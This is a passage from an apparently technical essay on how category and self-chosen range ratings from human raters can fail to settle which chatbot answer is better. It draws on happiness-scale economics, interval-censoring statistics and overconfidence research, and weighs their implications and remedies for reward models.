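Noisier data leads to a firmer choice because the noise already makes the choice partly random before the developer adds any randomness. Another sample of raters could easily have produced a different estimate. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) describes a common shortcut of solving the problem as if the bounds were known and then inserting the estimates. For A and B, the shortcut would give 80% at every noise level in the table.

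None of these rules settles which output in an open pair is better. Manski (2026) stresses that people can make a reasonable choice without accepting any one of the theories that fit the data. A developer who returns D instead of B under minimax regret has limited the possible loss, but hasn't learned that D is better. If the developer then saves "D beats B" as a training label, the next reward model will learn the developer's decision rule as if it were the rater's judgement.

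## When do category ratings settle which output is better?

A range such as [6, 9] has known endpoints, whereas the cutpoints between star ratings are unknown. If two raters give an answer [6, 9] and [8, 9], its average score lies between 7 and 9. If they give it three stars and five stars instead, the developer can't calculate such bounds without assuming where each category begins and ends. Coding the ratings as 3 and 5 and averaging them makes one such assumption, that every step between categories is equally large.

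Not knowing the cutpoints matters little if each answer has one fixed latent score and every rating uses the same cutpoints. An answer with four stars is then better than one with three, wherever the cutpoints are, but two answers with the same number of stars could be in either order. Applying an increasing function such as the exponential to every score changes the gaps between the scores but not their order.

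But raters often disagree, and the reward is then an average. Suppose two raters' latent scores are 3 and 3 for one answer and 1 and 4 for another. The first answer has the higher average, 3 versus 2.5. Stretching the top of the scale so that 4 becomes 6 raises the second answer's average to 3.5, which puts it ahead even though the individual scores are still in the same order.

### An ordering that reverses

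From here on, A and B are two answers that many raters have each placed in one of three categories. A's latent scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and B's with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The cutpoints between categories are −1 and 1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated "bad" | 14% | 25% |
| Rated "neutral" | 68% | 50% |
| Rated "good" | 18% | 25% |
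| Mean score | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mean after exponentiation | 1.82 | 3.08 |
| Median score | 0.1 | 0 |
| Median after exponentiation | 1.11 | 1 |

The exponential of a normal variable has mean $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$, so B's larger spread raises its mean. Exponentiation also moves the cutpoints from −1 and 1 to 0.37 and 2.72, so every rater stays in the same category and the percentages in the table are the same on both scales. Even unlimited category ratings couldn't show which scale is right.

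A weaker transformation can also reverse the order. Replacing each score $h$ with $e^{0.16h}$ makes each one-point step about 17% larger than the step below it, which is enough to make the two means equal.

An increasing transformation keeps the medians in the same order, because the middle rater stays in the middle. It also preserves the chance that a randomly chosen rater scores A higher than another rater scores B, which is 52% on either scale.

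### Bond and Lang's argument

Economists have argued about this problem because surveys often ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and researchers then compare the average happiness of two groups. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that researchers can almost never tell from such data which group is happier on average.

Two means keep their order under every increasing transformation of the scale only if one distribution dominates the other. A dominates B if, at every latent score, the share of raters above that score is at least as large for A as for B. In the example, neither answer dominates. The share of raters above 0.3 is 42% for both answers, but A has more raters above any lower score and B has more above any higher one. Stretching the upper part of the scale far enough therefore puts B's mean ahead.

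One of the two ways to establish dominance from category ratings makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. For three categories, Bond and Lang's 2018 empirical appendix gives the conditions for ranking A above B: nobody puts A in the lowest category, nobody puts B in the highest, and the share of raters who put A in the highest is at least the share who put B in the middle.

The reason is the same as for numerical ranges, where A's average lower bound had to be above B's average upper bound. Call the cutpoints $k_1$ and $k_2$. A's mean is lowest if all its scores are at the bottom of their categories, and B's is highest if all its scores are at the top. A's smallest possible lead is then

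$$(\text{A's share "good"} - \text{B's share "neutral"}) \times (k_2 - k_1).$$

If 60% of raters call A "good" and the rest "neutral", while 50% call B "neutral" and the rest "bad", A leads B by at least a tenth of the distance between the cutpoints, wherever the cutpoints lie. A single "bad" rating for A would remove this guarantee, because the lowest category has no lower limit. By the same reasoning, a guaranteed lead with five-star ratings requires that, after each of A's ratings loses one star, A's share of ratings at or above each star level is still at least as large as B's.

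Bond and Lang checked nine well-known findings from happiness research, on subjects such as income, age, marriage and disability. None met the conditions.

The other way is to assume a distribution. Ordered probit, which is ordered logit with normal errors, usually gives every group the same variance. One group's distribution is then a shifted copy of the other's, so the group with the higher mean dominates, and no increasing transformation can reverse the order. But if the variances differ at all, the distributions cross somewhere. When the group with the lower mean has the larger variance, the transformation $e^{ch}$ reverses the order once $c$ is greater than

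$$c = \frac{2(\mu_A - \mu_B)}{\sigma_B^2 - \sigma_A^2}.$$

For the example, this is 0.2/1.25 = 0.16. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger variance, $-e^{-ch}$ reverses the order instead, by stretching the bottom of the scale. Bond and Lang rejected equal variances in every case they studied. They also point out that failing to reject wouldn't have shown that the ranking was safe from reversal, since that requires the variances to be exactly equal.

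Bond and Lang's 2014 working paper, an early version with the same title, gives examples of such reversals. One comes from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered randomly chosen families in public housing a voucher to move to a low-poverty area. Years later, these families reported being happier than the control group. With cutpoints at 0 and 1 and normal distributions, their mean happiness was 0.60 and the control group's was 0.44. But the control group's happiness was more spread out, and the two means are equal at $c = 1.33$. Bond and Lang suggest that moving may have made both extreme unhappiness and extreme happiness less common.

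Their country rankings were even less stable. Ghana ranked as the happiest country when the transformation stretched the top of the scale and as the third least happy when it stretched the bottom. Great Britain stayed between second and eighth.

But some reversals require a very odd scale. To reverse the finding that American women became less happy relative to men, $c$ must be at least 3.9. On that scale, everyone who is "very happy" has a happiness between −0.02 and 0, while 5% of people are below −250.

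### How uneven would the categories have to be?

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, accept that reversals are possible but argue that most are implausible. They assume that the average latent score within a category is the same for every group. Changing the scale then only gives the categories new values, such as 1, 2 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3. If one group has the smaller share at or below every category, no increasing set of values can reverse the order of the two groups.

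A and B fail this test, because A has fewer "bad" ratings but also fewer "good" ones. A has the higher average rating if the categories are coded as 1, 2 and 3, but B has the higher average if the step from "neutral" to "good" is more than about 1.7 times the step from "bad" to "neutral".

A factor of 1.7 may be believable for a three-category scale, but over many categories even modest factors compound into extreme differences. If each step on an 11-point scale is $e \approx 2.7$ times the step before it, the top step is more than 8,000 times the bottom one. Kaiser and Vendrik regard factors above 2.7 or below its inverse, 0.37, as implausible. They cite a Dutch experiment by Studer in which people reported their happiness both on a continuous slider and in ten categories. Apart from the lowest categories, which few people used, each step was between about 0.4 and 1.8 times the one before.

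They then tested five influences on life satisfaction in a German survey with 557,999 observations and an 11-point scale. No choice of category values could reverse the harmful effect of unemployment. Only the effect of having children could plausibly be reversed, in an analysis where the original effect was already indistinguishable from zero.

Kaiser and Vendrik are less confident about scales with only three categories. By matching an American three-category question to a ten-point one, they estimated that the distance between the middle and top categories was 0.62 times the distance between the bottom and middle ones. The slight fall in American happiness as national income rose would reverse if this ratio were about 0.5, which they concede may be plausible.

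Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured scale use more directly. They summarise unevenness with one number:

$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the steps}}{\text{largest standard deviation possible}}.$$

$C$ is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. On a five-star scale, $C$ is about 0.2 if each step is 37% larger than the one before, which makes the top step 2.6 times as large as the bottom one.

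Researchers asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to place the numbers on a line to show how they had understood them. The average $C$ was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on how the researchers corrected for careless answers. About 36% of those who passed the attention and comprehension checks said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few people had a $C$ above 0.5. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, mostly gave somewhat lower figures.

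Even a numerical scale is therefore slightly uneven. If a rater gives a range of 6 to 9, the developer knows the bounds but can't be sure that the step from 8 to 9 means as much to the rater as the step from 6 to 7.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also re-estimated 28,522 effects from 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 60% of them could change sign under some increasing set of category values, but only about 25% could if $C$ had to stay within the range they measured. The effects that the papers' conclusions rested on almost never changed sign within that range if they were statistically significant at the 5% level. The sizes of effects depended much more on the category values than their signs did. The average ratio of the effect of unemployment to the effect of income varied from −2 to −5 within the plausible range. This suggests that the gaps between a reward model's rewards could depend heavily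 on the spacing of the categories, even when the order of the rewards doesn't.

By this measure, reversing the order of A and B takes a $C$ of 0.26, somewhat more than the average Kaiser and Lepinteur found. A very mild exponential was enough earlier because it applies to the latent scores, which differ between A and B even within a category. Under the normal distributions in the example, raters who call B "good" give it an average latent score of 1.90, while those who call A "good" give it 1.55. Assigning one value to each category removes that difference.

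Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that depend on such hidden differences speculative, since there is no evidence of these differences in the data, although the data can't rule them out. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that discrete and continuous measures of life satisfaction gave nearly identical regression results. This offers some reassurance, but more for a scale with 11 categories than for one with three, where each category covers a wider range of scores. Their participants were also describing themselves, and raters may space the categories differently when judging a chatbot's answers.

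### Ranking by medians

*Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2019) proposes comparing medians instead of means. In ordered probit and ordered logit, the errors are symmetric, so the estimated mean of the latent score is also its median. Researchers can therefore keep many earlier rankings by reinterpreting them as rankings of medians, provided the model allows the groups to have different variances.

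This keeps the ranking the same under transformations, but the ranking could still be wrong if the model is wrong. The medians of A and B are both in the "neutral" category, so we can't tell from the percentages alone which is higher. The estimates of 0.1 for A's median and 0 for B's depend on assuming normal distributions. If the two medians were in different categories, their order would be certain for any shared cutpoints and any distributions.

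Chen, Oparina and colleagues also developed an estimator that models the median as a function of other variables, without assuming that the distribution is symmetric or otherwise known. They showed how to compute it with mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Researchers had assumed this was impractical. The estimator's results on American survey data supported the finding that happiness had not risen with national income.

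For a developer, the bigger drawback is that the median measures something different from the mean. Suppose 60% of raters would score a medical answer 8 and the other 40%, who notice a dangerous error, would score it 0. Its median is 8 and its mean is 4.8, so it ranks above an answer everyone scores 7 by median but below it by mean. Whether the error should count depends on what the developer wants the reward to represent, which can't be determined statistically.

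### Raters with different cutpoints

So far we have assumed that all raters share the same cutpoints. If they don't, category ratings may not settle which of two answers is better, even when each answer has a fixed latent score. Suppose a lenient rater gives four stars to anything above 5, while a strict rater gives four stars only above 8. An answer with a latent score of 6 gets four stars from the lenient rater, and a better answer with a score of 7 gets three from the strict one.

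Three categories are too few to detect from the ratings alone whether groups use different cutpoints. Each group's ratings provide only two independent percentages, and the model uses both to estimate the group's mean and spread. A fourth category provides one more percentage, which Bond and Lang used to test whether groups shared the same highest cutpoint, assuming a normal or log-normal distribution. They rejected shared cutpoints in every case they could test, but a rejection could also mean that the assumed distribution is wrong.

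In *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, Goff (2022) examines what researchers can still learn when each respondent has their own cutpoints. Goff's main condition is that these differences are unrelated to the variable whose effect is being studied. Comparing rich and poor people may not meet this condition, since the rich might have a lower threshold for calling themselves satisfied. Comparing lottery winners with losing players is safer because chance decides who wins, as long as winning doesn't itself change how people use the scale.

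Under this condition, the difference in average category is a weighted combination of the individual effects, with no negative weights. If the effect has the same direction for everyone, the average category shows that direction. If some people gain and others lose, it may not show the overall direction, because the weights depend on where people's cutpoints are.

The same can happen with two answers. Suppose both raters give three stars to scores between 4 and 7 and four stars to scores just above 7:

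| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's latent score | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| First rater's stars | 3 | 3 |
| Second rater's latent score | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Second rater's stars | 3 | 4 |

A's average latent score is 1.2 points higher than B's, but B gets more stars. The first rater strongly prefers A but gives both outputs the same rating, because both latent scores fall in one category. The second rater slightly prefers B, and those two scores fall on either side of a cutpoint, so B gets the higher rating. Goff therefore doesn't claim that average categories can rank groups by their average latent scores.

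### What this implies for reward models

Nobody appears to have tested these results on reward models, so they apply there only by analogy. Reversals matter whenever a developer compares averages, and reinforcement learning compares average rewards even if every answer has a single latent score. Suppose one language model always writes answers with a score of 6, while another writes answers with scores of 9 and 2 equally often. The first has the higher average score, 6 against 5.5. If the right reward were the square of the score, the second would have the higher average reward, 42.5 against 36. Squaring the scores would not affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the answers.

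An ordered logit reward model normally gives every answer the same error variance. The answer with the higher reward then dominates and stays ahead under any increasing transformation, but this guarantee depends on the equal-variance assumption. Such a model would rank A above B but could not represent raters' greater disagreement about B. The assumption is least plausible for answers that divide people. For example, a joke may delight some raters and offend others, while a plain factual answer gets similar scores from everyone.

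A developer could let the variance depend on the answer, but the result can be strange when there are few categories. Bond and Lang give an example with these ratings:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest category | 55% | 55% |
| Middle category | 25% | 30% |
| Highest category | 20% | 15% |
| Fitted mean | −0.18 | −0.14 |

The first group's ratings are at least as high at every level, yet its fitted mean is lower. The normal model needs a larger spread to fit the extra ratings at the top, and because more than half of the ratings are in the lowest category, a larger spread also lowers the mean. A developer who compared two answers by their fitted means could therefore penalise one for getting more top ratings.

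It is safer to start by comparing the percentages of ratings at or above each star level. If A's percentage is at least as high as B's at every level, no choice of category values can put B ahead, assuming shared cutpoints and equal averages within categories. If A still passes this test after each of its ratings is lowered by one star, the assumption of equal averages is unnecessary. When A leads at some levels and B at others, as in this example, the developer can calculate the smallest $C$ that reverses the order. Kaiser and Lepinteur provide software for this and recommend reporting the result alongside the original estimate. If the order reverses at 0.05, the comparison is effectively unsettled, but if it holds until 0.6, uneven spacing probably doesn't change which output is better.

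These checks need many ratings for each answer. Three ratings, as in HelpSteer2, are far too few to estimate percentages. Developers could more easily apply the checks to large groups of answers, such as all answers from two versions of a chatbot.

Differences between raters need a different remedy. If each rater sees different answers, a developer can't tell from the ratings whether a rater is strict or happened to get bad answers. Assigning answers at random prevents strict raters from systematically seeing one kind of answer, but it doesn't help much when each answer has only one or two ratings. A developer could also ask every rater to score the same few reference answers and use the results to estimate each rater's cutpoints. Survey researchers do something similar with anchoring vignettes, which are descriptions of imaginary people.

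Having the same raters judge both answers avoids much of the problem. If a rater uses the same cutpoints for both answers and gives A four stars and B three, their latent score for A is higher, wherever those cutpoints are. Suppose 55% of raters give A more stars, 25% give both the same number and 20% give B more. Then between 55% and 80% of raters have a higher latent score for A, and this remains true under any increasing transformation of the scores, even a different one for each rater. But these percentages don't determine which answer has the higher mean latent score, because the minority who prefer B may prefer it strongly.

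To rank answers by their mean reward, a developer has to decide how much each step in quality is worth. Bond and Lang suggest tying the categories to a measurable outcome, as they had done when they scaled school test scores by how much education pupils later completed. For a coding assistant, the outcome might be the chance that the user's program works. Bond and Lang warn that different outcomes can lead to different rankings, and ask why a researcher who can measure the outcome wouldn't use it directly.

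## What goes wrong when raters choose their own ranges?

A numerical range has no unknown cutpoints, because the developer can read its bounds. But the rater chose those bounds, and a method that treats them as arbitrary can go wrong. In the earlier example, the rater gave answer A the range [6, 9] and answer B the range [5, 7]. If the latent scores are 6.2 for A and 6.8 for B, both ranges are correct, yet midpoint regression and the interval likelihood with a fixed $\sigma$ rank A above B. The bounds on A's lead are −1 and 4, so they correctly leave the order of A and B undecided.

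A careful rater could easily produce these ranges. A might be a long answer in which the rater may have missed a good point, so its range extends mostly upwards from 6.2. B might be a short, tidy answer in which the rater may have missed an error, so its range extends mostly downwards from 6.8.

### When an analyst can ignore the choice of bounds

*Ignorability and Coarse Data* (Heitjan and Rubin, 1991) gives two conditions under which an analyst can ignore how the bounds came about. The main one, coarsening at random, is the requirement introduced earlier with the interval likelihood, that a range must be equally probable for every latent score inside it. The table applies this condition to three ways of producing the range [6, 8].

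| How the range arises | Chance of [6, 8] if the score is 6.5 | Chance of [6, 8] if the score is 7 | Coarsened at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software cuts the scale at 6 and 8 for a tenth of raters, chosen by lot | 10% | 10% | yes |
| The rater always goes one point either side of the score | 0% | 100% | no |
| The rater always leaves 0.5 below the score and 1.5 above | 100% | 0% | no |

The first row is also a case of independent censoring, because the software picks the cuts without knowing the score. The censoring in the other two rows is informative. In the second row the midpoint is exactly right, so midpoint regression works, but in the third its target is always half a point too high. Informative bounds can therefore help a developer who knows the rater's habit, but they can mislead one who guesses it wrongly.

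Heitjan and Rubin's other condition is that the parameters that determine the scores are distinct from those that determine the coarsening. This condition fails if raters give wider ranges to answers with a lower average reward, regardless of where their own score falls within the range. The widths then contain information about the reward, and a model that doesn't use them loses that information.

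Coarsening at random is slightly weaker than independence. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, discuss an example in which the true value is 1, 2 or 3, and an observer learns only that it lies in one of the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 1}. Each value belongs to two pairs, and a fair coin decides which of the two the observer sees. Each pair therefore has probability 1/2 whichever of its members is the true value, so coarsening at random holds. The pairs overlap, so they could not have come from dividing the values into separate groups in advance. A biased coin can break coarsening at random. Gill and Grünwald conclude that such mechanisms will be very rare in practice.

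The exception cannot occur with ranges, because it relies on the set {3, 1}, which skips 2. On a scale of whole numbers, coarsening at random means that each range has the same probability given any score inside it. These probabilities add up to 1 across all the ranges containing 6, and also across all the ranges containing 7. Ranges that contain both numbers add the same amount to each total, so the ranges that end at 6 must have the same total probability as the ranges that begin at 7. Repeating the argument along the scale shows that the rater must behave like someone who first divides up the scale and then reports the part that holds the score. This is quite different from reading the answer and drawing a range around an impression of it.

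Ignoring an informative mechanism can change a practical conclusion. Heitjan (1993), in *Ignorability and coarse data: some biomedical examples*, reanalysed data from heart patients at Stanford. Once a patient receives a transplant, how long they would have survived without one is censored, because it can no longer be observed. Heitjan found significant evidence that this censoring was not ignorable, and the results suggested that transplants helped more than earlier analyses had found.

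### Where in the range the score lies

Let $q$ be the latent score's relative position in a range of width $w$, so that $s = l + qw$. The midpoint then exceeds the score by

$$\left(\tfrac12 - q\right) w.$$

A habit of leaving more room on one side of the score shifts the midpoint further when the range is wide. Suppose a recipe and a medical answer both have a latent score of 7, and the rater always places the score 80% of the way up the range. The rater is sure about the recipe and gives it [6.2, 7.2], but is less sure about the medical answer and gives it [3.8, 7.8]. The midpoints are 6.7 and 5.8. A reward model trained on many such ratings will learn to score medical answers about a point lower than equally good recipes, and more ratings will only make it more confident in that difference.

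If two answers share the same $q$, the gap between their scores is

$$s_A - s_B = (l_A - l_B) + q\,(w_A - w_B).$$

A's lead over B is $1 + q$, so A is better at every shared position. B can be better only if the rater treats the two answers differently, as in the example of the long answer and the tidy one. Answer D, with the range [3, 10], leads B by $5q - 2$, so D is better than B only if $q$ is above 0.4.

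Some evidence suggests that the width of a person's range depends on the value they are reporting. In *Self-selected intervals in psycho-physic experiments and the measurement of willingness to pay* (2022), 60 people listened to different sound environments in a laboratory and gave ranges for what they would pay to reduce the noise. The length of a range depended mainly on how much the person valued the improvement, not on the noise level. The ranges still gave reasonably consistent rankings. Paying for quiet is very different from rating chatbots, but the result shows that width and latent value can be linked even under well-controlled conditions.

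Ranneby and Yu, in *Estimation of WTP with point and self-selected interval responses*, show how much an average can depend on where the true values are assumed to lie within the ranges. They used a Swedish web survey about willingness to pay for improvements to a river. Among the people willing to pay something, 36 gave an exact amount and 47 gave a range. The average was 436.5 if values tended to lie near the bottom of the ranges, 489.5 if they were symmetric about the middle, and 542.5 if they tended to lie near the top. The first and last figures assume a triangular distribution, whose mean is a third of the way from the favoured end. Allowing the values to lie anywhere in the ranges would triple the spread, to roughly 330–649. A larger survey would reduce the standard error, which was about 68 for the middle estimate, but not the uncertainty about where the values lie within the ranges.

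Ranneby and Yu also fitted a Weibull distribution by interval likelihood. The estimated average was 420.6, lower than the estimate that deliberately favoured the bottom of each range, and its standard error was the smallest of all the methods. They took this as a sign that the distribution fitted badly, but a developer choosing by smallest standard error would have picked the Weibull fit.

### What follow-up questions recover

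A single range per person is not enough to determine where the values lie. *Interval censoring* (Oller, Gómez and Calle, 2007) proves more generally that the distribution of the underlying values is not identifiable unless the censoring has the constant-sum property, which justifies the usual simplified likelihood. Survey researchers have therefore looked for a second piece of information.

Yuri Belyaev and Bengt Kriström, who study how to value public goods, extended Turnbull's estimator to ranges that respondents choose freely in *Approach to Analysis of Self-Selected Interval Data* (2010). In *Two-step approach to Self-Selected Interval Data in Elicitation Surveys* (2012), they added a second question. The first step collects self-chosen ranges until a stopping rule is met. The endpoints of those ranges become the brackets for the second step, so the researcher doesn't have to invent any.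 Belyaev and Kriström prove that the resulting estimate of the distribution is consistent, without assuming a relationship between the ranges and the values inside them.

In a survey of salmon anglers in the Torne river, respondents were supposed to give either an exact amount or a range, but many gave both. Ekström (2010), in *Nonparametric estimation for classic and interval open-ended data in contingent valuation*, used these double answers to estimate the distribution of $q$ and applied it to the people who had given only a range. The basic version of the method assumes that $q$ has the same distribution for every range. A more flexible version lets the distribution vary with a feature of the range, such as its relative width.

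Ekström tested the method on simulated surveys of 200 people, a fifth of whom gave exact values as well as ranges. The standard estimator for censored data underestimated the values when they lay, on average, five-sixths of the way up their ranges, and overestimated them when they lay one-sixth of the way up. The new estimators stayed close to the truth in both cases. However, the people who gave exact values were a random fifth of the sample. In a real survey, people who can name an exact amount may place their ranges differently from those who can't.

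Angelov and Ekström (2019), in *Maximum likelihood estimation for survey data with informative interval censoring*, developed an estimator for follow-up data that assumes a parametric family for the values. Angelov, Ekström and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile regression with interval-censored data in questionnaire-based studies*, went on to estimate how the median, or another quantile, depends on other variables. This is the closest of these methods to a reward model. Data collection works as follows:

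1. A pilot sample gives free ranges with rounded endpoints. The researchers keep only the list of endpoints.
2. A new sample gives free ranges. In Design A, the software splits each range into two or three parts at randomly chosen endpoints from the list, and the respondent picks the part that holds the value.
3. In Design B, the software splits the range at the listed endpoint nearest its middle, then splits the chosen half again.

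For each stated range and each group of respondents, the method estimates how often the value lies in each part. It uses these shares to calculate $G_i(m)$, the probability that respondent $i$'s value is at least $m$, and chooses the coefficients $\theta$ that solve

$$\sum_i \left( G_i(\theta^\top x_i) - \tfrac12 \right) x_i = 0.$$

Here $x_i$ holds the respondent's characteristics and $\theta^\top x_i$ is the predicted median. Roughly, the equation puts half the values above the predictions and half below.

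Angelov and colleagues assume that respondents pick the part of the range that contains their value, however the software splits it, and that declining to answer doesn't depend on the value. They also require the characteristics to take only a few distinct values. A reward model could meet this last requirement if it used a few answer types as input, but not if it used the full text of each answer.

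Their simulations compare the method with an estimator by Shen that assumes independent censoring. In one setting there are three groups. In the first, 90% of values lie nearer the top of the stated range, in the second 70%, and in the third only half. A quarter of respondents skip the follow-up. With 1,500 respondents, the reported average coefficients imply these medians:

| Group | True median | Assuming independent censoring | Using follow-ups to estimate positions |
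|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 57.8 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 74 | 71.8 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 86 | 85.9 | 86.1 |

Shen's estimator is nearly right for the third group and 4 points too low for the first, so it exaggerates the differences between groups. It was also given the follow-up answers, but it treated each one as an ordinary, narrower range. Narrowing the ranges therefore does not remove this error if the analysis doesn't account for how people place them.

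The correction needs a lot of data. The table shows the relative bias in the estimated step from one group to the next, where the true step is 12.

| Respondents | Assuming independent censoring | Using follow-ups to estimate positions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4% | 12.6% |
| 500 | 17.5% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 17.5% | 1.9% |
| 1,500 | 17.3% | 0.4% |

In another setting, with two characteristics and 100 respondents, Shen's estimator often had the smaller overall error and sometimes even the smaller bias. The simulated responses also satisfied the new method's assumptions about follow-ups. Angelov's *Methods for interval-censored data and testing for stochastic dominance* proposes two-sample tests, designed for self-selected ranges, to check whether two groups differ at all.

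Follow-ups can also show which item in an individual pair has the higher latent score. In the next table, repeated follow-ups halve the ranges of A and B, and the rater always picks the half containing the latent score.

| Follow-ups per answer | A | B | Higher midpoint | Verdict from the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [6, 9] | [5, 7] | A | open |
| 1 | [6, 7.5] | [6, 7] | A | open |
| 2 | [6, 6.75] | [6.5, 7] | B | open |
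| 3 | [6, 6.375] | [6.75, 7] | B | B |

Midpoints give the wrong order until the second follow-up, while the bounds are never wrong. But a rater who could place A between 6 and 6.375 would be unlikely to have given the range [6, 9]. An unsure rater can only say which half is more likely to contain the true value, and Angelov and colleagues used this follow-up question in their survey of food prices in the Philippines. If each choice is right 60% of the time, treating three choices as hard bounds produces a range that contains the score only 22% of the time.

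Asking for a best guess avoids this, because the original bounds stay in place. Press and Tanur, in *Relating Respondent-Generated Intervals Questionnaire Design to Survey Accuracy and Response Rate*, asked students at two American universities for facts such as their grade average and number of library fines, together with the lowest and highest values they thought possible, and checked the answers against university records. Their estimate of the average gives each person's best guess a weight proportional to

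$$\frac{1}{(u_i - l_i)^2 + (u_{\max} - l_{\min})^2},$$

where $l_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest bounds anyone gave. Suppose one rater guesses 8 with the range [7.5, 8.5] and another guesses 5 with [3, 7]. The weights are 60% and 40%, and the estimate is 6.8 instead of 6.5. This improves accuracy only if people with narrow ranges are closer to the truth, and Press and Tanur warn that confidence doesn't guarantee it.

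### Ranges that miss the score

So far every range has contained its latent score. Psychologists have tested how often people's ranges contain the truth by asking questions with known answers, such as the population of a city. They ask for a range that should contain the answer with a stated probability. When people's ranges contain the answer less often than that, psychologists call the result overprecision.

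McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and students about both the industry and the students' university. People gave better-centred ranges on the subject they knew, but also narrower ones, and the two effects cancelled out. An expert's range is therefore more informative than a novice's, but no more likely to contain the true value.

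Soll and Klayman (2004) traced part of people's overconfidence to random variation in how wide they make their ranges. The main cause was that the ranges were too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* recounts that Soll and Klayman's participants were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave each bound separately with 90% confidence, although the two formats should produce the same range. In one such comparison, according to an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, the single ranges contained the true value 39% of the time and the ranges built from separate bounds 57% of the time.

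Other formats do better still. In a procedure described in *How To Survey Confidence*, experts give a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and only then say how confident they are in the range. The resulting 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. Haran's doctoral thesis tests a format in which people divide 100% probability among intervals covering the whole scale. Ranges calculated from these answers contained the truth significantly more often than 90% ranges that people drew directly. In an example from Hu and Simmons (2019), who re-examine whether the format reduces overconfidence, a person assigns 8% to 41–50, 23% to 51–60, 48% to 61–70 and 21% to 71–80, which makes 51–80 a 92% range.

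It is unclear how far these hit rates apply to ratings of chatbot answers, because nobody can look up the correct score. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, distinguishes uncertainty about a knowable fact from uncertainty about a chance outcome. A rater's doubt about whether a cited court case exists is of the first kind, and ranges that express it will probably be too narrow, like those in the experiments. Doubt about how a randomly chosen user would react is closer to the second kind, and ranges that express it may be too wide. *Wide of the Mark* found that people's distributions were too wide for chance events with known probabilities. If the rater's doubt is about taste, such as how much a rude tone should count, there may be no correct answer for the range to include.

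A developer can still measure something similar by showing raters a fact-check of the answer after they give a range, asking them for a single score, and counting how often that score falls inside the range. This tests the range against the rater's own better-informed opinion, which may be all that a latent score can mean here.

A single range that misses the latent score can make a false ordering look certain. Suppose the rater gives A [7.5, 8.5] and B [5, 7], while the latent scores are still 6.2 and 6.8. B's range contains its score, but A's is too high. The bounds now imply that A leads by 0.5 to 3.5 points, when A is really 0.6 points worse. Narrowing the original ranges to 40% of their width could cause the same error, because A's range would become [6.9, 8.1] and B's [5.6, 6.4], which no longer overlap.

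If each range independently contains its score half the time, both ranges in a pair are correct only a quarter of the time. Many of the resulting orderings would still be right. A settled pair is in the wrong order only if the distance by which the winner's score falls below its range, plus the distance by which the loser's score exceeds its own, is larger than the gap between the ranges. The two-point gap between A and C therefore tolerates larger misses than the one-point gap between B and C.

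### What the remedies cost

Each remedy deals with a different fault and replaces one assumption with another.

| Remedy | Cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | one to three extra questions per range | raters can say which part holds their score |
| A best guess | one extra number per range | the guess is the score the developer wants |
| Bounds set by software | many answers per output | raters answer correctly and the bounds don't sway them |
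| Repeated items | a second rating of some outputs | the rater's opinion is stable and the first range forgotten |
| Direct comparisons | at least one per overlapping pair | comparisons and ratings reflect the same idea of quality |
| Wider ranges | fewer settled pairs | the developer knows how far ranges miss |

Having software set the bounds removes the rater's choice. Cheng and colleagues' uniform interval procedure does this. *Interval Privacy* (Ding and Ding, 2021) describes another such procedure, designed to protect people's data. The software draws a random threshold, such as a salary, and the respondent says only whether their own value is above it. A willing respondent can then answer a second question with a new threshold inside the remaining range. The thresholds don't depend on the value, so coarsening at random holds by design. The thresholds must also vary from person to person,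 as with the interval likelihood.

When thresholds $U$ are spread evenly over the scale, Ding and Ding give a simple unbiased estimate of the average. On a scale from 0 to 10, each "above $U$" counts as $2U$ and each "not above $U$" as $2U - 10$, and the developer averages the results. Individual contributions are very noisy, with standard deviations of about 3.1 and 3.4 if all raters share latent scores of 6.2 and 6.8 for two outputs. Each output would then need about 240 yes-or-no answers before the expected gap of 0.6 reached two standard errors. A rater also has to know whether an output deserves more than, say, 6.5, which may be what the rater was unsure about.

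Repeated items mainly help find bad ranges. If a rater gives B [5, 7] one week and [7.5, 8.5] a month later, at least one range excludes the latent score, unless the rater's opinion has changed. Repetition won't reveal that a rater sets every upper bound too high, because the rater makes the same error both times.

Direct comparisons avoid the question of position, since the rater doesn't have to put either output on a scale. Of the ten pairs among A, B, C, D and E (where E has the range [8, 9]), six have overlapping ranges and need a direct comparison. If a lead of one point has the effect that the Bradley–Terry model gives it, raters would choose B over A 65% of the time, and about 43 comparisons would put that share two standard errors above one half. This method needs far fewer answers than random thresholds do, but it shows only which output is better and relies on a particular error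 model. A developer who compares only overlapping pairs will never discover when the ranges put a non-overlapping pair in the wrong order, so it makes sense to compare a random sample of those pairs too.

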